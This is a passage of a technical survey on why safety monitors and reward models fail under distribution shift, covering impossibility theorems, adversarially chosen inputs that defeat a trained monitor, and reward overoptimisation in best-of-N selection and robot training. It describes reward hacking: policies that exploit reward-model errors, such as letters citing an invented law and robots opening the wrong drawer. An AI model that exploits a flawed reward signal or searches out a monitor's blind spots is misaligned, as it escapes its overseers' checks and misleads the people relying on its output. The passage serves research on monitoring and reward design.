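Now let 10% of deployment posts be Korean, with no Korean possible under P. Take any consistent learner and build two new ones from it. Both copy its verdict on every post that P can produce. On Korean posts, one always gives the correct verdict and the other always gives the opposite. (Nobody could write either program without knowing the answers already, but the proof only needs them to exist.)

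The two learners have the same risk under P at every n, so both are consistent. If every Korean post has a definite label, the second learner errs on the whole 10% regardless of how many training examples it has.

The right features can still make a monitor work on Korean. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) gives two conditions on a representation, the features that a classifier receives in place of the raw input. The features must keep the information needed to predict the label in both training and deployment, and they must have the same support in both. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for every classifier with the lowest possible training risk to also be as good as possible in deployment. If a language model gives a Korean post the same features as its English translation, the post is outside the training support as text but inside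 it as features, so a guard model built on that language model could classify it correctly.

However, the features with this property cannot be identified from labelled data from P alone. Ruan and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch result: for every deployment distribution outside the training support where a learned representation beats a useless one that maps all inputs to a single point, there are many others where it does strictly worse. They propose using outside information. Their main example is CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The captions supply the outside information, since people describe a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog in similar words.

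Making the features look alike can also discard useful information. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that the usual theory ignores this loss. It also shows that forcing the two feature distributions to match exactly is often wasteful, and gives a bound that depends on how much of the deployment support the training support covers. For a monitor, features that erase the difference between two languages might also erase a tone that separates a threat from a joke.

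### When somebody chooses Q after training

The result for unlimited ratios concerns one fixed Q. It does not extend to the worst Q, because the order of the choices matters. If every input has a definite label, so that the Bayes risk is zero, both of these statements can be true of the same learner, with Q ranging over the distributions that satisfy the proviso above:

$$\text{for each } Q,\;\; R_Q(f_n)\to 0;\qquad\text{but}\qquad \sup_Q R_Q(f_n)=1\;\text{ for every } n.$$

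In the first statement, Q is fixed before the training data accumulate, whereas in the second, someone chooses Q after training stops at some n. Let $E_n$ be the set of inputs on which the trained monitor is wrong. The probability of $E_n$ under P shrinks as n grows, but as long as it is above zero, an opponent can choose Q to be P conditioned on $E_n$, and the monitor is then wrong on every input drawn from Q.

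If the monitor's error under P is 0.1%, the density ratio on $E_n$ is 1,000, the value at which the bound above no longer rules out any error rate. If more training cuts the error to one in a million, the opponent's ratio rises to a million, and the error under the new Q is still 100%.

In practice the opponent has to find an input in $E_n$, and the theorem does not cover how hard that is. An opponent who tries random inputs from P would need a thousand attempts on average to find an error at the first error rate and a million at the second, so more data slows this opponent down. But people who attack a chatbot instead modify prompts that almost worked, and a smaller $E_n$ is not necessarily harder to reach that way.

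### A changed labelling rule

Suppose now that the correct labels change, so that there are two functions, $\eta_P$ and $\eta_Q$, and two best rules, $f_P^{*}$ and $f_Q^{*}$. A consistent learner approaches $f_P^{*}$. Even if the inputs are distributed exactly as before, its excess risk in deployment tends to

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\,2|\eta_Q(X)-\tfrac12|\cdot\mathbf 1\{f_P^{*}(X)\neq f_Q^{*}(X)\}\big],$$

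which is zero only if the two rules agree wherever it matters. (Ties, where $\eta_P$ is exactly one half, need separate treatment.) Say 4% of forum posts recommend the newly allowed add-on. A monitor that has learned the old rule perfectly is wrong about all of them, an excess of 4 percentage points. A poorly trained monitor that caught only half of them under the old rule is wrong about 2%. In this case additional training data makes the monitor worse.

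Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, part of a set of course notes, presents a bound that covers both sorts of shift. For a learner that chooses from a class H of finite VC dimension V by minimising its training errors, with high probability,

$$R_Q(\hat f)\le R_Q^{*}(H)+2C\sqrt{V/n}+2\,\mathbb{E}_P|\eta_P(X)-\eta_Q(X)|+2\,d_{TV}(P,Q),$$

where C is a constant and $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. Only the second term shrinks with n.

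The bound holds but is often pessimistic. When slang grows from 1% to 30% of posts, the total variation distance is 29 percentage points, so the last term allows 58 points of extra error however much data there is. For the same shift, the density-ratio argument with B = 30 shows that a consistent learner's excess error goes to zero. More generally, Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) note in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* that bounds based on a discrepancy between the two distributions hold under broad conditions but do not necessarily guarantee consistency.

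### Importance weighting

If developers know the density ratio, they can use it during training. Shimodaira proposed in 2000 that each training example's loss should count ρ(x) times, and proved that the resulting estimator is consistent. The reason is an identity. For any loss ℓ,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\rho(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

so the weighted loss on training data estimates the ordinary loss in deployment.

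Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, write that maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, loses its consistency under covariate shift and that weighting restores it. Consistency is lost only if the model is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and labels, a qualification that also goes back to Shimodaira. Tian (2024) derives this briefly in *Lecture 3*. The true label probabilities give the lowest expected loss on any single input, so a model that can express them on every input minimizes its expected loss by doing so, no matter how often each input occurs.

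The one-feature monitor is an example of a model too simple to be right on every post. A positive multiplier gives the right verdict on 90% of its training posts, and a negative one does so on the other 10%, where the feature takes extreme values. Minimising the number of training errors gives a positive multiplier, which is wrong on 10% of those posts. If the two shares are swapped in deployment, the same monitor is wrong on 90%. The ratio is at most 9, so this error exactly reaches the bound of B times the excess risk. With weights, the extreme posts count nine times as much and the others a ninth as much. Training then gives a negative multiplier, which is wrong on only 10% of deployment posts.

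A correct model with a fixed number of parameters can predict well outside the training support. If the log-odds of harm are a linear function of the features, enough varied data from one region determine that function everywhere. But data from that region can't show that the function stays linear outside it.

Weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In the slang example, 10,000 training posts include only 100 slang posts, which would carry 30% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted data are worth about 1,050 posts drawn from Q. Developers also rarely know ρ, and estimating it can be harder than the original problem. Kpotufe and Martinet note that typical guarantees for such methods are dominated by the error in estimating the ratio, which can be far larger than the best method's error. Weighting also can't help where P assigns zero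 probability, because there are no training examples there to weight.

### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Unlabelled deployment data are usually plentiful, since every prompt a chatbot receives is an unlabelled example. Domain adaptation means learning from labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that no algorithm can use the unlabelled examples to remove the difficulty.

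They examine three assumptions that might make adaptation possible:

- covariate shift, so that each input has the same label probabilities in both settings
- similarity between the two input distributions, as measured on a limited family of sets
- the existence of one rule, in a simple class known to the learner, that has a low error in both settings

Covariate shift combined with either of the other two is not enough to guarantee success.

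One of their constructions places inputs on a number line. The training inputs are at positions 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, all labeled 0, and the deployment inputs are at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, all labeled 1. The learner may use any threshold rule, which labels everything below some point 1 and everything else 0. Covariate shift holds because no position ever has two different labels. The input distributions are also similar, since their shares in any interval differ by at most one sixth. Some threshold is perfect for training and another is perfect for deployment, but every threshold that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on at least five of the six deployment inputs. With 1,000 positions of each sort, the shares in any interval would differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and such a threshold would be wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 deployment inputs. A developer who compared this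 month's traffic with the training data on broad features could therefore see almost no difference and still have a monitor that fails on almost every input.

The positions do not overlap here, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the result does not depend on this. If every position has a tiny probability under both distributions, a learner with a limited sample will still almost never see the ones that matter. This is compatible with the limit result for a fixed Q, because a flexible enough learner would eventually see them. Ben-David and colleagues count a learner as successful only if its sample size depends on nothing but the desired accuracy and confidence and works for every permitted pair of distributions. For any such sample size, some permitted pair makes the tiny probability too small for the sample to reveal those positions.

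They also show that reweighting can make results worse. Without access to the true ratio, the version they study sets weights to make the training inputs resemble the unlabelled deployment inputs on a family of intervals. For some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data, this greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

Ben-David and Urner (2012) later found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these can be unlabelled examples from deployment, and the number of labelled examples needed is the same as in ordinary learning. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) tabulate the error bounds in this literature in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*. Most of these bounds contain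 a term that nobody can estimate from the available data, so a developer usually can't calculate them for a monitor.

### How quickly error falls

If labels vary smoothly, so that similar inputs have similar values of η, training data near an input are informative even when no training example matches it. Kpotufe and Martinet use this to replace the density ratio with a comparison of neighbourhoods. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x, and let Δ be the diameter of the input space. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C above zero satisfies

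$$P(B(x,r))\;\ge\;C\,(r/\Delta)^{\gamma}\;Q(B(x,r))$$

for essentially every deployment input x and every radius up to Δ. If the density ratio has a ceiling, γ is 0. If part of Q lies outside the training support, γ is infinite. For the plane that cuts through the cube, γ is 1, the difference between their dimensions. This is the case that consistency alone could not handle, and smoothness rescues it.

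Take the simplest version of their theorem, in which η can change at most in proportion to distance, Q spreads fairly evenly over d dimensions, and there is no special assumption about how many inputs have η near one half. With training data only, the best guaranteed excess risk under Q then shrinks, up to constants, as

$$n^{-1/(2+d+\gamma)}.$$

A tenfold reduction takes $10^{2+d+\gamma}$ times as much data, so each additional unit of γ multiplies the data needed by ten. The same theorem also shows how useful labels from P are compared with labels from Q. With d = 2 and γ = 4, a million labels from P are about as useful as a thousand from Q. The matching lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so in this setting unlimited unlabelled data would not improve the rate.

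The exponent γ also depends on the direction of the shift. It may be finite for a monitor trained on broad data and deployed in a narrow domain, but it is infinite for one trained on the narrow domain and deployed broadly.

Two recent papers add results on regression, the estimation of a numerical function such as η. These results apply to monitors through the inequality given earlier, under which the excess classification risk is at most twice the root mean squared error, provided both are averages over Q. Wang and colleagues consider deployment inputs that lie close to a smooth d-dimensional surface within a D-dimensional training distribution, as one person's handwriting might within a large image collection. They found a phase transition in the best rate. If the distance from the surface is below a threshold that depends on the sample sizes, the rate is the same as if the inputs were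 exactly on the surface. Above the threshold, the rate also depends on the distance.

This low-dimensional structure mainly makes deployment labels more valuable. With D = 10, d = 2 and a function that changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs, a million training examples are equivalent to roughly 100 deployment labels. With no deployment labels, the formula on either side of the threshold reduces to a rate determined by all ten dimensions.

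Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, covers inputs with no outer limit, for which the transfer exponent can be infinite even though learning is possible. The theory uses the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[p(X)^{-\gamma}\big],$$

where p is the training density and γ is now a free parameter. The quantity is large when deployment inputs often fall where training data are thin. Let γ* be the point beyond which it becomes infinite. With training data only, the mean squared error falls about as fast as $n^{-\gamma^{*}}$, or at the ordinary rate without a shift if that is slower. In two dimensions and with the same smoothness, the ordinary rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data. If γ* is 0.1, it takes about ten billion times as much. In some cases, training and deployment data together give a faster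 rate than the better of two estimators that each use only one source.

The theorems identify the quantity that governs the speed of convergence, but developers cannot look up its value for a chatbot. Kpotufe and Martinet acknowledge that γ is unknown in practice, and they give a procedure that requests deployment labels only when these would help. All of these rates also assume a distance under which nearby inputs have similar labels. This is doubtful for prompts, since one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

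### Data that keep changing

The distribution of a forum's inputs keeps changing, rather than switching once from P to Q. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) drops the two fixed distributions and lets the inputs be any random sequence, including one whose inputs depend on one another or whose frequencies never settle. He assumes noiseless labels and asks which sequences allow a learner to be universally consistent, meaning that its long-run average error on future inputs goes to zero whatever the true labelling function is.

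The answer is a single condition. Let $\hat\mu(A)$ be the long-run share of inputs that fall in a set A. Universal consistency is possible if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu(A_k)]\to 0\quad\text{for every shrinking sequence } A_1\supseteq A_2\supseteq\dots \text{ with nothing in common to all.}$$

Equivalently, the condition can be stated by sorting all possible inputs into a countable list of kinds. However the inputs are sorted, the long-run share of future inputs whose kind has not appeared among the first n must go to zero as n grows.

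The condition holds for independent draws from one distribution, for every stationary process (one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time), and for some processes whose frequencies never converge. A forum whose players keep inventing slang may fail it. If 20% of posts always use a word coined in the past month, then after any amount of training, 20% of all future posts will use words that the training data did not contain. No learner that stops receiving labels can be universally consistent on such a forum.

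Updating on unlabelled inputs does not enlarge the set of learnable sequences, but it allows a single learner to succeed on every sequence that meets the condition. Hanneke constructs such a learner, whereas no learner that freezes after training can do this when the inputs are points in a continuous space. If the correct label also arrives after each prediction, a strictly larger set of sequences is learnable whenever there are infinitely many possible inputs.

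Hanneke also proves that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine, even in the limit, whether a sequence permits universal learning. A developer therefore has to assume that it does. The setting is also easier than an attack, because the inputs do not depend on the learner's verdicts.

### Small changes to each input

A more restricted opponent might move each input from P by at most a distance ε, for instance by altering a few pixels of an image. Adversarial training is a common way to reduce the resulting adversarial error. It minimises the worst-case value of a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy.

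Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex surrogate loss is consistent for this problem. Even with unlimited data, minimizing the worst-case surrogate loss does not always minimize the adversarial error. This result covers the logistic loss, which is calibrated for ordinary classification.

In the counterexample, harmful and harmless inputs are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so no rule can tell them apart. The best choice is to give every input the same verdict and be wrong half the time. Suppose a model scores every input 1/n except the centre, which it scores −1/n. As n grows, all the scores approach zero, which is the ideal score when both labels are equally likely, and the worst-case logistic loss approaches its minimum. But the model flags harmless inputs everywhere except the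 centre, and the opponent can move any harmful input to the centre, where the model passes it, so the adversarial error is 100% for every n.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) gives the exact condition. Under reasonable assumptions, a loss φ is adversarially consistent for all distributions if and only if

$$\inf_{\alpha}\tfrac12\big(\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)\big)<\varphi(0).$$

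In other words, when both labels are equally likely, a score of zero must have a higher average loss than some other score, so that training pushes scores away from zero, where a tiny change can flip their sign. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). A loss that is 1 for all negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of 1 and stays there does meet it, since its average is 1 at a score of zero and only one half at a score of 1. This loss is flat over long stretches, which makes it harder to minimise. Giving up convexity matters less for a neural network, because its training problem is not convex in the weights anyway.

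The failure also seems to be unusual. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that for distributions with a density, a typical convex loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the rule with the lowest adversarial error is unique, apart from trivial differences. If the harmful and harmless inputs follow two bell curves of equal width along a line, the rule is unique when ε is less than half the distance between their centres. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) calls the counterexample's distribution "fairly atypical" and proves bounds on the speed of convergence that also apply to convex losses, though these depend on the distribution. So the impossibility result rules out a guarantee that covers all distributions, but it is weak evidence that adversarial training with cross-entropy fails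 on any particular task. Its larger limitation for chatbots is that it assumes attackers make only small changes to an input, and rewriting a prompt from scratch is not a small change by any obvious measure.

### Shifts that the limit argument survives

The limit argument holds under covariate shift from P to any Q that is fixed independently of the trained model and gives zero probability to every set of inputs that has zero probability under P. It also holds if an adversary picks Q after training, as long as one fixed bound on the density ratio applies at every n. If Q is confined to a thin slice of the training support, the argument also requires smooth labels. Outside the support, it requires either a correct model that extends there or features that map the new inputs back into the support. The argument fails if an adversary can choose Q with no bound on the density ratio, and if the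 correct labels change, the model converges to the wrong rule.

Developers have finite data, so they need a number as well as a limit. Under covariate shift, the density-ratio bound also applies to the total error:

$$R_Q(f)\le B\,R_P(f).$$

This is more useful than the version for excess risk, because a test on fresh examples from P can bound the total error directly. If a monitor makes no mistakes on 60,000 such examples, its error under P is at most about 0.005% at 95% confidence. With a ceiling of 1,000, its error in deployment is then at most 5%. The ceiling is an assumption about future users that the test cannot establish. It may be defensible for an internal tool whose users send much the same requests every month. A public chatbot accepts whatever anyone types, so there is no obvious reason for a ceiling of 1,000, or even a million, to hold.

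## Reward models under optimisation: theorems and experiments

With a reward model, the developer causes much of the shift between training and use, and can therefore limit some of it. Here P is the distribution of answers that people compared to produce the training data, and Q is the distribution of answers that the chatbot gives after the developer uses the reward model to train it or to choose among its drafts. Whether a low error under P is useful under Q depends mostly on how hard the developer optimises against the reward model and how well the comparisons cover the answers that optimisation favours.

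### Why optimisation finds overrated answers

Write r*(x, y) for the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and r̂(x, y) for the reward model's score. The score is the quality plus an error:

$$\hat r(x,y)=r^{*}(x,y)+e(x,y).$$

Choosing answers with high scores favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model greatly overrates. For example, if the model has learned that good complaints cite the law, the top-scoring drafts of a customer's complaint about a lost parcel will include some clear, firm letters and perhaps a few that cite a consumer law that does not exist. Underrating a good letter does less damage, because another good letter can usually take its place.

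Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the usual training objective. A chatbot's policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which it gives each answer to each prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage of training. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

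where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets the size of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.2, if one answer scores 1 point more than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 148, whether the extra point comes from quality or from error. Reducing β increases both this factor and the risk of overoptimisation. Overoptimisation curves go back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022).

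### An accurate estimate and a bad policy

A reward model can converge on its training distribution and still lead to a bad choice of answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove both halves of that statement in one setting. They assume the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in quality:

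$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^{*}(x,y_1)-r^{*}(x,y_0))}}.$$

People choose the better answer 73% of the time if its quality is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. Comparisons can identify only differences in quality, as Liu and colleagues note, because adding a constant to the quality of every answer leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that quality is linear. Each answer has a known list of d features φ(x, y), usually the numbers in the last layer of a language model (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B), and

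$$r^{*}(x,y)=\theta^{*}\cdot\varphi(x,y)$$

for some unknown weights θ*. The standard estimate θ̂ maximises the likelihood of the observed choices, which amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the two answers in comparison i. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^{*})\cdot z_i\big)^2}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

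where C is a constant and γ depends on the range of the rewards. The left-hand side is the estimate's error in a norm weighted by the data. In plain terms, it is the typical error in the predicted difference between two answers, averaged over the pairs that people actually compared. It goes to zero as n grows, much as consistency requires. But an error in a weight that hardly any comparison depends on adds almost nothing to this average, so the weight can stay badly wrong.

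The counterexample has one prompt and four possible answers, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Answer | Features | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare A with B n − 1 times, and B with C once. The comparisons of A with B pin down the second weight. The only information about the first weight comes from the single comparison of B with C, and B, though worse by a full point, wins it 27% of the time. When that happens, the estimated first weight is positive and either A or B gets the top score. A greedy policy, which always gives the top-scoring answer, then loses at least 1 compared with D. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1. (As n grows it in fact approaches 0.27.)

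The proof of their theorem changes the sampling distribution with n, although the theorem is worded as if one distribution produced this loss at every n above 1. One step also assumes that n is above 500. The answers and their qualities stay fixed, but the data always include exactly one comparison of B with C, so its share of the data is 1/n. If that share were fixed, however small, the failure would disappear as n grew. For example, if one comparison in 1,000 were between B and C, a million comparisons would include about 1,000 of these, C would win about 730 of them, and the greedy policy would choose D.

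So the theorem is compatible with the limit argument for a fixed source of comparisons that covers every relevant feature. It shows that no number of comparisons is enough for every way of collecting them. As in Devroye's result for classifiers, the bad distribution changes with the sample size. If nobody ever compared B with C, the first weight would stay undetermined, and the greedy policy could remain wrong however many other comparisons were collected. Real reward models have thousands of features and a finite budget for labels, so some weights will probably be estimated from very few comparisons.

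Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. Their method considers all the weights that are compatible with the data, up to the error bound above, and judges each policy by the lowest value that any of these weights gives it. For a single prompt, this means scoring each answer as

$$\hat\theta\cdot\varphi(y)-b_n\,\|\varphi(y)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $b_n$ is the error bound and the norm is large for answers whose features the comparisons barely cover. (Σ is the average of $z_i z_i^{\top}$ over the comparisons.) In the example, A and B both depend on the poorly known first weight, so their scores drop sharply. The score of D depends only on the second weight. Nobody compared D with anything, but the many comparisons of A with B reveal its quality. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

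The general guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best policy, or of a policy the developer would be content to match. They don't have to cover bad answers, because pessimism lowers the estimated reward of anything they don't cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee applies to linear rewards with fixed features, but developers typically train the whole network. For non-linear rewards, the paper's error bound contains a term that more data does not remove, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a bound that goes to zero exists. They say their algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network, and they treat the KL penalty as a rough substitute for the algorithm.

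### Best-of-N selection

With best-of-N selection, the density ratio is easy to bound. A given draft y can win only if it appears among the N drafts, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance that any single draft is y. Writing $\pi_N$ for the policy that results,

$$\pi_N(y\mid x)\;\le\;N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The general density-ratio bound requires this upper limit, which holds by construction, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. If the reward model was trained on a random sample of this chatbot's own answers to the same kinds of prompts, then for any fixed N the damage from its errors shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

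With finite data the selected drafts can come close to the ceiling. Suppose that 0.1% of the parcel drafts cite the invented law and that the reward model scores these above all others. One of them wins whenever at least one turns up, which has probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^N.$$

That is about 1% at N = 10, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. A developer who checked the reward model on random drafts would find this mistake only once in 1,000 drafts. The chance of sending such a letter at N = 1,000 would stay below 1% only if the drafts that cause this mistake made up less than about 0.001% of what the chatbot writes.

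Could a cleverer way of selecting drafts avoid this? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on what any method can achieve with a given reward model. They measure the reward model's error on the chatbot's ordinary answers,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^{*}(x,y))^2\big],$$

and the coverage of the policy π* that the developer hopes to match,

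$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\!\left[\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A large C means poor coverage. If π* draws at random from the best 1% of the chatbot's answers, C is 100. For any selection method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of π* by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the reward model is typically off by 0.04, the shortfall at C = 100 can be 0.1 however many drafts the chatbot writes. Aiming for the best 0.1% of answers raises C to 1,000 and the possible shortfall to 0.32. The bound goes to zero as ε does, so a consistent reward model is enough in the limit if C stays fixed, but more ambitious targets need a more accurate reward model.

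Best-of-N does not always reach this limit. With quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that its shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

As N grows, the first term falls because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the batch is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sum reaches its minimum of roughly 0.09 at about N = 3,400. At N = 1,000,000 the second term reaches 1, so the bound no longer rules out anything. By the same rough estimate, an ideal method would fall short by 0.01.

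A tighter proof could not close this gap, because for every N there is a case in which best-of-N loses about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, much more than ε when ε is small. Huang and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell where the turning point lies, especially for an individual prompt. However, best-of-N is nearly optimal when π* raises no answer's probability by much more than the average factor C. This condition holds when answers are either right or wrong and π* draws evenly from the right ones.

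### A pessimistic alternative to best-of-N

Huang and colleagues also give a method that does reach the limit, up to a constant factor. It aims to give each answer with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The chatbot writes N drafts, and the program uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the drafts in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draft, whatever its score.

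In the parcel letter example, suppose 0.1% of drafts cite the invented law and score 1, although their true quality is 0. Another 9.9% are good and score 0.9, and the remaining 90% are mediocre and score 0.5, both correctly. For these numbers, the theory recommends a β of about 0.01, which puts the threshold at 0.80. Mediocre drafts then get no weight, good ones become about 10 times as likely as before, and those citing the invented law become about 20 times as likely. The customer therefore gets a letter citing the invented law about 2% of the time. This rate stays the same as N grows, whereas under best-of-N it rises towards 100%.

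The result depends on β. If β were 0.0001, the threshold would rise to 0.9 and every letter sent would cite the invented law. The recommended value is roughly ε/√C, but developers usually know neither ε nor C, so they have to tune β by experiment. Huang and colleagues argue that this is still easier than tuning N. For a given β, their guarantee holds for every large enough N, so extra drafts cannot push performance below the guaranteed level.

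### Overoptimisation on school maths

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school maths problems, where true quality is whether the final answer is correct. For each problem, they drew random batches from 20,000 answers written by Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. They used four reward models, with between 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

With the smallest reward model, OASST, best-of-N using 8,192 drafts was 5.6% less accurate than Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers. The pessimistic method ended 0.9% more accurate than those answers, which is within the margin of error. In plots for several chatbots with the same reward model, accuracy rises and then falls as N grows, while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is the typical pattern of overoptimisation.

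With the two largest reward models, however, best-of-N raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.0% and 12.4%. These results fit the theorems, in which a smaller ε reduces the damage at a given N and best-of-N is nearly optimal for right-or-wrong answers. The comparison slightly favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. The results therefore give little evidence that 8,192 drafts are too many for a good reward model, although they are too many for a weak one.

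### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In the parcel example, optimisation makes a very rare mistake common. It can also amplify mistakes that were common from the start. In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained simulated robots with reward models that score camera images. One task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward model, Robometer, estimates from eight frames the probability that the robot completed the instructed task.

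Before this training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of 512 test runs. In 14.1%, it failed and opened the upper drawer further, which counts as a wrong-drawer failure. Averaged over five training runs, Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same robot on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised both rates.

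The effect carried over to a physical robot arm in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

Two ordinary checks would have missed the problem, because the success rate went up and Robometer looked accurate overall. Given one success and one failure by the untrained robot, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were runs in which the robot got almost nothing done, and those are easy to recognise. Given a success and a wrong-drawer failure, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. As with rare harms, average accuracy can be high even when accuracy is poor on the cases that matter.

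The exponential formula for KL-penalised training explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more frequent. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if and only if its average score is above the average for all runs. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Training therefore replaced idle failures with a mixture of successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though successes scored slightly higher.

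This rule needs only the robot's behaviour before training, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict the effects of training. Their predictions were correct for all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward that they tested, and they made seven of these predictions before training. In a task where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, they predicted that training would favour the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

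Stronger optimisation also produced the classical pattern in two runs where a program learned to choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the robot's controller. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell.

Robometer is a general-purpose model that was not trained on labelled runs of this robot, so its mistakes don't contradict any consistency theorem. The study covers only two tasks, with a few training runs for each reward, but it shows that overoptimisation can do harm without moving the system far from its original distribution. In the main experiment, the frequency of wrong-drawer failures increased by a factor of less than two, a density ratio far below those in the best-of-N example.

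### A judge that stayed calibrated

Optimisation does not always degrade the reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a case from November 2026 in which a judge remained accurate while the model it was training changed. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI, reads a maths problem and a solution and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. They asked each question with the two options in both orders, averaged the results, and adjusted the probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. They then kept the judge fixed.

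They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps with this probability as its reward. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the true answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%.

The training problems also had known answers, so the judge could be checked on all 25,600 solutions that the model wrote during training. Its calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model but read in the usual way from its next-word probabilities. The calibrated judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the trained model's true accuracy throughout. If the trained model had been learning to exploit the judge, the average score should have climbed above the true accuracy.

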